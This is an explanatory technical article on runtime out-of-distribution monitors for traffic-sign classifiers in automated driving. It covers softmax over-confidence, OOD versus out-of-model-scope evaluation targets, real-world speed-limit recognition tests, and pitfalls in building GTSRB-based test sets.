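# Runtime out-of-distribution monitoring for traffic-sign recognition in automated driving

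## What a traffic-sign monitor does and why a car needs one

Traffic-sign recognition is the part of a car's software that finds road signs in camera images and works out what they mean. Cars use it to show the driver the speed limit and warn a driver who exceeds it. More automated cars also use it to set their own speed or stop at a junction. It usually relies on a classifier, a neural network that takes a small image of one sign and assigns it to one class on a fixed list. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a widely used public collection of training images, has 43 classes, so a classifier trained on it has 43 possible answers. On the road, cars also encounter foreign signs, new signs, advertisements, stickers on the backs of lorries, and familiar signs covered in snow.

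A runtime monitor is a component that runs alongside the classifier while the car drives. For each image, it either passes the classifier's label to the rest of the vehicle or withholds it. Engineers build such monitors mainly for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the classifier's training data. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution (ID).

### From the camera to the car

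When a car approaches a 30 km/h sign at the edge of a village, a detector scans the camera frame for regions that look like signs and puts a box around each one. The software crops the boxed region and passes it to a classifier, which returns a label, here "speed limit 30". A fusion stage combines this label with other information, mainly the road's limit from a digital map, to determine which limit currently applies to the car, and the car acts on the result.

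*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), a survey of monitoring methods, describes a research system with this split, in which the object detector YOLOv2 finds the signs and a small five-layer network classifies them. Other systems do both jobs with one network. The division still matters because each part can fail while the others work. The detector can mistake a billboard for a sign, the map can be out of date, and fusion can select the wrong source.

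The last step is acting on the result, which can mean anything from showing a symbol on the dashboard to braking. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), the system that tells drivers the current limit. The car must display the limit and must either warn a driver who exceeds it or try to keep the car within it. The speed control may reduce engine power and, in cars and vans, may also brake at up to 3 m/s². The driver can override it. *Vehicle Assistance* (2026), a test protocol from the European car-safety rating programme Euro NCAP, defines an "intelligent" adaptive cruise control that takes its set speed from the recognised limit, with or without the driver's confirmation. If the car doesn't require confirmation, a mislabelled sign can lead to a wrong speed without any action by the driver.

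### Why the classifier always names a sign

The last layer of the classifier computes one number, a score, for each of the 43 classes. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that look like probabilities. If z₁ to z₄₃ are the scores, the share of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₄₃))

Every share is positive, and the 43 shares add up to 1. The class with the largest share becomes the label, and engineers usually call that share the classifier's confidence.

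Suppose the detector draws a box around part of a billboard advertisement that shows a red ring around a dark figure on a white background. Let the classifier's scores (invented for this example) be 8 for "speed limit 30", 5 for "speed limit 50" and 0 for each of the other 41 classes. The exponentials of these scores are about 2,981, 148 and 1 for each of the other classes, and they add up to about 3,170. The classifier therefore returns "speed limit 30" with a confidence of 2,981/3,170, or 94%. "Speed limit 50" gets 4.7%, and the other 41 classes together get 1.3%.

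The formula reserves no share for "none of these". Even if the billboard gave all 43 classes the same score, each would receive 1/43, or about 2.3%, and software that picks the largest share would still choose a sign. The 94% is also less informative than it looks, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. If every score were 6 lower, with the best class at 2 and most of the others at −6, the confidence would still be 94%. Low scores for every class might have hinted that the picture resembles nothing on the list, but the division removes that hint.

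A billboard can score highly for one of the 43 signs because the network learns features that separate the signs from one another, such as coloured rims and the shapes of digits. If the training images include no billboards, nothing in training lowers the scores when a billboard has those features. Schotschneider and colleagues describe the result as over-confident error, in which a network extrapolates the patterns it has learned to a new kind of object and is likely to give it a wrong label with high confidence. Some strange images do yield a flat spread of shares, so low confidence has some value as a warning. Adding a 44th class for "not a sign" would only partly fix the problem, because the network would have to learn that class from examples too, and nobody can collect examples of everything that is not a sign.

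### A switch between the label and the car

A monitor adds the option to reject an input, which softmax lacks. It doesn't change the classifier's label but controls whether the car uses it. For the billboard, it should withhold "speed limit 30". It doesn't supply a replacement label, so the rest of the car has to operate without one.

A monitor can withhold a correct label, which is a false alarm, or accept a wrong one, which is a missed error. A monitor that withholds every label never misses an error but is useless, so the designer has to trade false alarms against missed errors.

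The survey by Schotschneider and colleagues groups monitors by what they examine. Some examine the image before or while the classifier processes it. For example, a second network can be trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, and the monitor raises an alarm when that network rebuilds a new image badly. Other monitors read the classifier's inner layers, where each artificial neuron produces a number called its activation, and compare these activations with those produced by the training images. The rest use the classifier's output. They may check whether the shares it assigns to the sign classes are unusually even, or run the classifier several times with random parts switched off and measure how much the answers vary.

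According to the survey, image monitors handle obvious anomalies well but struggle with subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Inner-layer monitors reveal more about why something went wrong, though they often need a lot of computing power. Output monitors are the simplest, but over-confidence affects them most directly: the billboard at 94% would pass any check that accepts labels above 90%. The survey concludes that no single monitor covers every risk and recommends combining them. This judgement is based on a reading of the literature, as the survey did not run the methods against each other. Researchers often use traffic signs for this work, and GTSRB is among the test data for five of the sixteen methods in the survey's overview.

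The survey includes only monitors that stay outside the classifier and leave it unchanged. A practical advantage of these monitors is that a manufacturer can add one to a classifier that has already passed its safety checks, without retraining it or repeating the checks.

### One stop sign, from cause to hazard

A classifier can mistake a billboard for a speed-limit sign even when all its parts work as built, so a check for faulty hardware or crashed software finds nothing. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from systems that do the wrong thing without having a fault, under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

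The standard comes with a cause-and-effect model, which Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, apply to a road sign that orders drivers to stop. The model has four stages, and the example runs through them in order:

1. The car meets a stop sign of a design that the network has never processed before. This is the triggering condition, the circumstance that exposes a weakness.
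2. The network did not train on similar signs and fails to generalise to this one. The standard's term for such a weakness is a functional insufficiency. It was there all along, and on most days it did no harm.
3. The network fails to recognise the sign correctly. This is the output insufficiency, in plainer words a wrong output.
4. The car does not register that it should stop, and drives on into the junction. This is the hazardous behaviour, and it belongs to the vehicle as a whole.

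The third stage does not always lead to the fourth. If the network mistakes the new sign for another sign that also orders a stop, the label is wrong but the car still stops. The first stage does not always lead to the third either, because a network can label an unfamiliar image correctly. What a monitor should withhold therefore depends on whether it is meant to catch unfamiliar images or wrong labels.

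Abrecht and colleagues suggest monitoring for unseen data as one possible remedy. A monitor acts between the wrong output and the hazard by keeping the wrong label from the software that plans the car's path. For a stop sign, withholding the label is not enough, because a car that treats "no label" as "no sign" will drive into the junction just as it would have with the wrong label. The monitor prevents the hazard only if some later part of the car reacts to the alarm, for example by slowing down.

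In a second example from the same paper, a classifier monitor gives no protection. Someone has placed an adversarial patch in the scene, a printed pattern designed to confuse neural networks, and the detector misses the stop sign. Without a detected box there is no crop to classify, so neither the classifier nor its monitor runs. The hazard is again a car that fails to stop, but the remedy has to be different, such as training the detector on patched images or adding a second kind of sensor. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that engineers should start from the underlying weakness rather than the wrong output, because several weaknesses can lead to the same output. Their paper covers networks that detect objects or label every pixel and excludes single-label classifiers, but its causal model still applies to them because it applies to any element of a system.

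### How cars on sale perform

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) has been compulsory on new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024, so sign reading is now an everyday function whose results outsiders can measure. The European Commission's regulation requires a test drive of about 400 km on public roads, with at least a quarter of the distance on each of three road types (urban, non-urban, and motorways or similar) and at least 15% in darkness. To pass, the car must have the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each road type.

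The requirement covers only signs of standard size and design that are properly positioned, unobstructed, free of significant damage, and visible in the weather conditions. It excludes signs affected by fading, graffiti, foliage, snow or fog. These conditions are much of what a monitor is meant to detect, so a car can pass the test without being checked on how it handles unfamiliar inputs. The regulation does require something close to withholding a label. In certain circumstances where the system has no speed limit available, the dashboard must show a dedicated signal, and if the car displays an assumed limit, it must put a question mark next to the number.

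In June 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, published a comparison of this distance score with a stricter one. Its testers spent more than three weeks driving three cars over a little more than 4,500 miles. Besides the distance score, they recorded at every change of speed limit whether the car showed the new limit correctly. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for all three:

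| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars clear the 90% line when accuracy is measured by distance, but only the BMW would if it were measured by change of limit. The MG can be right for nine-tenths of the distance and wrong at a quarter of the changes because long stretches under one limit dilute the errors. For example, on a 100 km drive with 20 changes of limit, a car might get five changes wrong and show the wrong limit for 1.8 km each time. It would be wrong for 9 km, which makes 91% by distance and 75% by change. Yet drivers most need the information when the limit changes. Slow displays do not explain the gap, because Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world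 tests*.

Thatcham scored the speed limit shown on the dashboard, which is the output of the whole chain, so the MG's 25.7% of failed changes should not be read as a classifier's error rate, and even less as a rate of OOD failure. The failures include limits that the car misread and limits that it missed, and some had little to do with the camera. Thatcham's Yousif Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled with LED speed-limit signs and in the countryside, where its map data was weaker. Three cars are also a small sample, though Thatcham considers their systems representative of about 10% of those in new cars.

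In *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, Awan (2026) reports that all the cars tested displayed speed limits that do not legally exist in the United Kingdom, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. If adaptive cruise control uses the displayed limit, such a reading can make the car brake or accelerate hard.

### Which of these errors a monitor could catch

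A Belgian road test from July 2026 is a clear example of an error that a classifier monitor cannot catch. Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which performs most driving tasks while the driver watches and remains responsible. The group's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h road segments tested in the Brussels region. Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* reports that this was 16 of 29 segments, and that the test used one new Model 3 in dry weather, with settings that did not allow the car to exceed the limit it had recognised. The top speed in those 16 segments averaged 44 km/h.

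In many cases the car briefly showed a 30 sign, which it had read correctly, and then displayed a limit of 50. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that the change came a few seconds later, with no new sign in between, and that the ordinary sign reader of a Citroën C3 got every sign right on the same routes. The signs were therefore legible, and in these cases something after the classifier replaced a correct 30 with a wrong 50. The cause could be an outdated map or a fusion rule that gives the map too much weight. According to the preamble to the EU's ISA regulation, real numerical signs should take precedence over any other information in the vehicle. A flawless classifier monitor would have correctly accepted the 30, and the car would still have driven at 44 km/h.

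This was a small test by an advocacy group, covering about 400 km over three days. Tesla did not respond to questions from Reuters, whose report appears in Claims Journal as *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The Dutch regulator RDW, which had approved the system in April, said it would consider the findings and that conclusions about a vehicle system need a thorough evaluation. The exact percentages matter less here than the sequence on the screen.

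A car can also label a sign correctly but be wrong about whether it applies. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) drove with FSD and had to intervene at time-restricted speed limits, such as those in school zones, more than 90% of the time. Once, the car read a school-zone limit correctly but obeyed it in the evening, long after it had ceased to apply.

The table below sorts the cases by their place in the chain. The second column is an inference from what observers noted on the road, since none of these tests examined the software's internal workings.

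| Error | Where it probably arose | Could a classifier monitor catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billboard labelled as a speed limit (the softmax example) | Classifier | Yes |
| Trouble with LED signs | Detector or classifier | Only if the classifier gave a wrong label |
| 100 mph on a British road | Classifier, map or fusion | Only if the classifier gave a wrong label |
| Wrong limits in the countryside | Map | No |
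| 30 read, 50 displayed | Map or fusion | No, the label was correct |
| School-zone limit in the evening | Relevance | No, the label was correct |

The impossible British limits show how hard the sorting can be. If the classifier misread another sign as "100", a monitor might have caught the error. A list of the limits that exist in the country, which is roughly what Al-Ani recommends, would also have caught it. But if a reading of 10 mph came from a genuine sign at the entrance to a private car park, the classifier read it correctly and the mistake was to apply the sign to the public road.

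The same difficulty arises on Belgium's cycle streets, where cars may not exceed 30 km/h or overtake cyclists. The Tesla did not show the correct limit on any of the six that Johanna.be tested. The cycle-street sign may not be one the system can recognise. It would then be a novel class, for which every available label is wrong, and a monitor would have had good reason to step in. Or the car may have recognised the sign but lacked the Belgian rule that goes with it. The display looks the same in both cases, and they could be distinguished only with a record of the labels the car assigned internally.

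## Deciding what the monitor should withhold

An engineer can design a monitor to withhold either the label of any image that is unlike the training data or any label that is wrong. These goals overlap because a classifier usually gets worse as images become less like its training data, and much of the research uses the first goal as a stand-in for the second. But the two goals require opposite decisions on some ordinary signs.

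### Two targets, four signs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give each job a formula. In both, x is an image, and the monitor returns 0 to accept the classifier's label or 1 to withhold it. Let D_ID be the in-distribution domain, meaning all images that come from the same distribution as the training data. A perfect OOD monitor is then

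m*(x) = 0 if x is in D_ID, and 1 otherwise.

This formula does not include the classifier, so the ideal monitor stays the same if the manufacturer replaces the classifier with a better one trained on the same images.

The other formula needs the label f(x) that the classifier f gives to the image, and the true label Ω(x). The images that f labels correctly make up its model scope:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

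A perfect monitor for this classifier is

m_f*(x) = 0 if x is in D_f, and 1 otherwise.

An image outside D_f is out-of-model-scope (OMS). Every classifier has its own scope, so retraining changes which images the monitor should stop.

Nobody can program the OMS formula into a car, because software that knew the true label would not need a classifier. It works as a marking scheme for tests, where people have already labelled the images. Guérin and colleagues stress that OOD and OMS are two ways of evaluating monitors and not two types of monitor. A team can build a monitor from the training images in the usual way and score it against either target. Four signs show how the scores come apart:

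| Sign and label | Familiar image? | Correct label? | OOD target | OMS target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 50, read as 50 | Yes | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| Clean 50, read as 80 | Yes | No | Accept | Withhold |
| Snowy stop sign, read as stop | No | Yes | Withhold | Accept |
| Foreign sign that is not on the list | No | No | Withhold | Withhold |

When the classifier reads the clean 50 sign as 80, the error is in-distribution, so a perfect OOD monitor lets it through. The same monitor withholds the correct label for the snowy stop sign, which lowers availability, the share of the time in which the function delivers a usable label.

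Averly and Chao (2023) take much the same position in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, where they propose rejecting whatever the deployed model cannot predict correctly, regardless of the cause. Terminology still varies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for an input that fails to activate the internal features a network is known to rely on. By that definition, an input could be out of scope even if the network's answer is right.

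### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An image can be unfamiliar for very different reasons. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, distinguish five kinds:

- **Novel class.** The sign or object is not on the classifier's list, so every available label is wrong.
- **Covariate shift**, which they call distributional shift. A known sign looks different because of snow, fog, brightness or rotation, but its correct label is unchanged.
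- **Noise.** A small sensor fault or interference degrades the image, which still shows a recognisable sign.
- **Sensor anomaly.** A severe fault destroys the content. The image may be black, or its pixels may be displaced so badly that there is nothing left to read.
- **Adversarial change.** Someone makes a small modification designed to produce a confident wrong label.

The OOD and OMS targets always agree on inputs from a novel class. On inputs with covariate shift, noise or adversarial changes, they agree only when the classifier fails, which may be rare if the classifier is robust.

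The kind of input also affects what the car can usefully do after an alarm. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey by some of the same researchers, points out that a backup sensor can help when a camera is faulty, but that the response to a novel class should not rely on getting a better estimate later. For example, a car in fog may read a sign correctly from 20 metres closer, but moving closer will not correct the reading of a sign that the classifier has no class for.

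Except for novel classes, it is hard to say where unfamiliar inputs begin. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of everyday photographs in steps and recorded a classifier's accuracy, which fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increased. The choice of which step first counts as OOD is largely arbitrary. If it is the first step, a perfect OOD monitor rejects about four correct labels for every wrong one among the images at that step. The same problem arises for a road sign at dusk, because the light changes gradually.

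### Three signs that strain the definitions

Suppose a classifier trained on German signs meets a Belgian sign warning of children, with the figures drawn a little differently. The label "children" would be correct, so under the OMS target the monitor should accept it. The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, however, uses Belgian signs as novel classes for a classifier trained on German ones. It scores withholding as correct for every novel-class sign, whatever the label, so accepting the correct "children" label would count as a missed error.

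*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses a better name for this case, sub-class shift. In its example, a classifier that separates apes from bears is shown a breed of ape that was missing from its training images, and "ape" is still the right answer. A Belgian sign is therefore a novel class only if its meaning is missing from the German list, and whoever assembles a test set has to check each sign for this.

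An LED speed-limit sign raises a similar problem. Suppose all the training images show painted signs with black digits on white, and the LED sign shows bright digits on black. The class is known and its meaning is the same, so this is a covariate shift under the five-part scheme. In the 2024 survey by Ferreira and colleagues, it would fall into a separate category for known objects with new attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained in summer. They separate these cases because removing noise or switching to a backup camera doesn't help with them. They call the category "semantic shift", which is unfortunate because many other papers use that term for novel classes.

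The OMS target is easy to apply to the LED sign, where the monitor should accept the label if it is right. It is harder to apply to a sign so deep in snow that a human could not read it. If the sign underneath is a 30 and the classifier answers "30", the label matches the sign, and withholding it counts as a false alarm. But the image contains no digits, so the classifier was right by luck, and the next snow-covered sign may be an 80. One could instead treat the image as an anomaly with no correct label, in which case the monitor should always withhold the answer. Guérin and colleagues call the OMS target unambiguous, but that is true only once someone has decided what the true label is. They face the same difficulty when they ask whether a badly over-brightened picture of a dog is still a dog.

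For traffic-sign recognition, the sensible rule is probably to label what a person could read from the image. A stop sign may then count as readable under snow that would hide a speed limit, because its octagonal outline is enough to identify it.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested how much the choice of target matters by assuming perfect OOD detection. They took familiar images from three public collections, none of which shows traffic signs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of objects and animals, and SVHN contains digits from house numbers. They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets: three with novel classes, three with covariate shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three with adversarial attacks. This gave 27 OOD sets, which they tested with two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

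The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could easily simulate a perfect detector by rejecting every unfamiliar image and accepting every familiar one. They then counted the classifier's errors. Recall here is the share of wrong labels that the detector withholds, and precision is the share of withheld labels that are wrong.

With novel classes, a perfect out-of-distribution detector always had a precision of 1, because the classifier mislabels every image from a class it doesn't know. But the detector's median recall over the 18 novel-class scenarios was below 0.93, so in most of them it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all on familiar images. For covariate shifts and adversarial attacks, recall was lower still, and precision also fell because the detector rejected many unfamiliar images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

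The exact figure of 0.93 depends on the mix of images in the test, so it should not be assumed to hold on the road. In an invented example, a test has 10,000 sign images, half of them novel, and the classifier is right on 99% of the familiar half. It makes 5,000 errors on the novel signs and 50 on the familiar ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 99% of the errors. If only 100 of the 10,000 signs are novel, the classifier makes 100 errors on those and 99 on the rest, and the same detector catches about 50%. Novel signs are presumably rare on most drives, so a perfect OOD detector could miss a far larger share of the errors in normal traffic than it did in the experiment.

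The researchers also compared six real monitors. Two, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box, use the activations in the classifier's last layer before the output. The other four use the output scores. They are maximum softmax probability and energy, each with and without ReAct, a technique that clips extreme activations. For each pair of monitors, the researchers used a statistical test to check whether one was consistently better across the 54 scenarios.

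Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall when the target was classifier errors (OMS), but not when it was OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also clearest under the OMS target. A manufacturer that picked its monitor from a table of OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one. Every monitor except Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold, ran at the alarm threshold that best balanced precision and recall, so the results don't show how the monitors would rank at thresholds chosen before the test.

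Jaeger and colleagues make the same objection to OOD scoring, that it gives a monitor credit for accepting familiar images even when the classifier gets them wrong. They compared methods from four research fields on their ability to detect classifier failures, using everyday photographs, house numbers, wildlife pictures and medical images. The simplest method, the largest softmax share, performed better overall than the more elaborate ones, but it can still be over-confident.

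### Why one might still want an OOD alarm

Withholding the label of a novel sign is never a false alarm, so OOD detection is the right target if foreign and newly introduced signs are the main worry. However, detectors do not distinguish novel classes from harmless changes in appearance. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detection algorithms at the threshold where each rejected 75% of novel-class images, and found that they also rejected a significant portion of the altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly. A traffic-sign monitor that behaved this way would withhold some correct labels in snow.

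*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) responds by counting known classes as in-distribution whatever the conditions, so the monitor should accept the snowy stop sign. Under this definition, the monitor is no longer meant to flag many of the images that caused false alarms. It still misses a clean 50 sign read as 80, and the definition adds a new gap because a stop sign misread in the snow now also counts as in-distribution.

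A stronger argument for OOD alarms is that they can reveal a change in the car's surroundings. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system deployed at night, where the objects are familiar but performance is likely to suffer. If a car normally raises an alarm on one sign in a hundred and suddenly does so on one in five, it has probably driven into fog or across a border, and slowing down may be wise even if most labels are still right. Guérin and colleagues accept this use. They suggest calling a set of images OOD when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit, but they point out that detecting a decline over time is a different problem from judging a single image.

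OOD alarms are also easier to check after a drive. A test team only needs to know that it was snowing to check whether a monitor detected snow, but checking whether it caught misclassified signs requires someone to label every sign. Guérin and colleagues reply that labelled test sets already exist, so measuring OMS performance is easy. This is true for laboratory comparisons but not for a fleet of cars sending back millions of unlabelled images. Neither OOD nor OMS detection requires labels while the car is driving.

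Many monitors described as OOD detectors may not measure unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A monitor based on those features scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Changing what the monitor should withhold doesn't solve this, because a monitor that relies on the network's features will miss a novel sign whose features resemble those of a known one.

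### Wrong labels that do no harm

One criticism of the OMS target is that it considers only the label, when what matters is whether the car does something dangerous. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, using a standard control problem in which a neural network balances a hinged pole on a cart by pushing the cart left and right. They defined safety as keeping the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. They varied the gravity and the pole's length and mass, and averaged the results of 100 simulations for each setting.

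In many settings, the motion became very different from anything in the training environment while the safety margin stayed high. Unfamiliarity was sometimes a real warning, since the controller did perform worse under stronger gravity and with certain pole lengths, but using it as a general alarm would have produced many false alarms. Lin and colleagues propose basing the alarm on a prediction of whether the system is about to break its safety rule.

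Sign errors also differ in how much they matter. Reading a 50 km/h sign as 30 makes the car slow down, and reading it as 80 may make it speed, but neither has much effect in a queue moving at 10 km/h. However, a monitor for the rule "do not exceed the speed limit" has to know the limit, which the sign reader is supposed to supply. The method of Lin and colleagues assumes error-free knowledge of the map, the vehicle's state and the obstacles around it. For traffic signs, then, their argument is a good reason to weigh errors by their consequences, but the label still has to be checked.

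### Using more than one target

If unfamiliar images and wrong labels are separate problems, a car could check for each separately. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give every image two scores, one for familiarity and one for confidence in the label, and accept the label only if both scores exceed their thresholds. On a general image benchmark, adding the familiarity score helped considerably with images very different from the training data, but only marginally with similar ones. Foreign road signs look a lot like domestic ones, so the familiarity score would probably help little with them.

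*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, April 2026) proposes dividing runtime monitoring among three monitors. The first uses sources such as position sensors to check the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The OOD monitor uses only the input data. Under the proposal, any monitor that reads the network's internal values or output is an OMS monitor, and testers should judge it by whether it catches errors. Many methods published as OOD detectors would therefore be reclassified as OMS monitors. For traffic signs, an ODD monitor could use satellite positioning to detect that a car approved only for German signs had entered Belgium, without examining any signs.

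They tried the scheme on a network that finds runways in images taken from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach, the OOD monitor measured four properties such as brightness and saturation, and the OMS monitor compared the network's internal values with those from training. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 ordinary test images. The table gives shares of all images:

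| Monitor | Wrong and withheld | Wrong but accepted | Correct but withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Each of the three monitors caught about a fifth of the network's errors, and the OMS monitor withheld less than half as many correct outputs as either of the others. Because the monitors caught largely different errors, combining them caught nearly half, but it also withheld 39% of the network's correct outputs.

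When images were artificially degraded with the heaviest noise, the OOD monitor rejected all of them. The network was wrong on 81.6% of these images, so the monitor withheld many errors, but it also withheld every correct output. The OMS monitor caught only about one in seventeen of the errors. In the thickest artificial fog, the OOD monitor withheld about 96% of the errors and about 94% of the correct outputs, which is close to switching the function off. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such degradation is rare in practice. It clearly is acceptable for a broken camera, but the case is less convincing for fog on a road, since the network was still right on 70.7% of those images. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors still leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

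## Building a test set from German, Belgian and other sign images

To test a monitor, a team needs images of familiar signs, whose labels the monitor should mostly pass on, and unfamiliar images, which it should flag. The familiar images usually come from GTSRB. The unfamiliar ones have to be taken from another source or made, and a poor choice can make a weak monitor look excellent or a good one look ineffective.

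### The German and Belgian datasets

*The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) presented GTSRB as the dataset for a competition at a neural-network conference. It has more than 50,000 images in 43 classes, including distant, tilted and partly hidden signs in varied light and weather. *DARTS* (2018), a study of attacks on sign classifiers, gives the total as 51,839 images, with 39,209 for training, which leaves 12,630 for testing. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) reports that the signs measure between 15×15 and 250×250 pixels, with a 10% margin around each. In the smallest images, each digit of a speed limit is only a few pixels wide, so even some "familiar" images are hard to read.

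Class sizes in the training set are very uneven, with 2,250 images of the 50 km/h limit and only 210 of the 20 km/h limit. A monitor that learns what is normal from these images has few examples of the rare classes and may raise more false alarms on them. An average over all images would barely show this.

BTSC, the Belgian counterpart, is much smaller, with about 7,000 images in 62 classes. Its images come from a larger collection of Belgian road scenes. *Review. Machine learning techniques for traffic sign detection* (2017) reports that this collection has 9,000 still images with 13,444 annotations of 4,565 physical signs, or about three views of each sign.

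The abbreviations are easy to confuse. GTSDB is a separate German set of 900 whole road scenes for testing detectors. BTSD usually means the Belgian road scenes, but in *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026) it means a Bangladeshi dataset with 15 classes.

### Thirty pictures of one sign

GTSRB's training images come in tracks of 30, each recorded as a car approached one physical sign. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which publishes the dataset, no sign has more than one track, so the 39,209 training images show about 1,307 different signs. The 210 images of the 20 km/h limit show seven signs.

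Each of these images is one of 30 that show the same sign. If a team sets aside a random 20% of the images for testing, an average of 23 of the other 29 images of a test image's sign stay in the training set. The chance that none of them does is 0.2²⁹, which is practically zero. Nearly every test image therefore has close copies among the images used to train the classifier and the monitor, which engineers call leakage.

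Leakage inflates the classifier's measured accuracy, and it can inflate a monitor's measured performance even more. Suppose a monitor measures how far an image lies from the nearest training image. In this invented example, close copies lie at a distance of about 1, new physical signs of a known class at 3, and signs of a novel class at 4. With a random split, the team sees familiar images at 1 and novel ones at 4, sets the alarm at 2 and reports a nearly perfect monitor. But every sign on a new road is a new physical sign, so even those of known classes lie at 3, and the monitor withholds almost all of them. If the team had kept all pictures of each sign on the same side of the split, it would have seen that the monitor had to separate 3 from 4, which is much harder than separating 1 from 4.

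GTSRB's official split into training and test images takes the tracks into account, which was not standard practice before. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp et al., 2012) points out that it is unclear whether earlier studies had the same physical sign in both the training and the test set.

The leak can return when a team splits the official training images again to get a validation set for decisions such as where to put the alarm threshold. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) used 35,000 of these images for training and 4,209 for validation. Since 35,000 is not a multiple of 30, at least one track must have images in both sets, and a random split would have divided nearly all of the tracks. This overlap makes validation results unreliable, though it need not affect the published scores if the familiar images in the final test came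 from the official test set.

The repeated pictures also make a test seem to provide more evidence than it does. Thirty false alarms could come from thirty signs or from one faded sign that the car passed once. The official test set no longer records which images belong together, so a team that wants to count by physical sign has to hold out whole tracks from the training set. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) describes the Slovenian DFG dataset, which has a quarter of each category's signs in the test set and keeps all images of one physical sign on the same side of the split.

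### Photographs of something else

The quickest way to get unfamiliar images is to use an unrelated dataset. In *Increasing Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks via Accuracy Monitoring*, Shao, Yang and Ren (2020) mixed 18,000 German sign images with 12,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of everyday objects and animals. They labelled the photographs "NULL", meaning none of the 43 sign classes. The classifier was bound to get every photograph wrong, so its accuracy on the mixture could not exceed 60%, and it scored 51.47%. That score depends on the share of photographs in the mixture, and with half as many the same classifier would have scored about 64%.

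Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested monitors for a GTSRB classifier with eight sources of unfamiliar images, including indoor and outdoor scenes, plants, animals and random noise. The simplest monitor, which uses only the largest softmax probability, reached an AUROC of 98.96%, meaning that it scores a random unfamiliar image as more anomalous than a random familiar one about 99 times in 100. Six of the eight standard methods they compared scored between 98.96% and 99.80%.

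These scores barely distinguish the methods, and they come from an easy test. In a car, the detector passes on only regions that look like signs, so the monitor will rarely receive an image of a living room or a frog. It will receive advertisements, stickers and signs outside the classifier's classes. Photographs of unrelated subjects are still useful as a minimum check, since a monitor that accepts them as known signs is not worth testing further.

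Signs from another country are much closer to what the detector would pass on, but the two datasets differ in more than the signs. The cameras are different, and the image compression and the margin around each sign may be too. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), which compares several sign datasets, had to drop a cropping step for one of them because its images were already tightly cropped. A monitor may react to such a difference in every foreign image, and the test would then count this as recognising novel signs.

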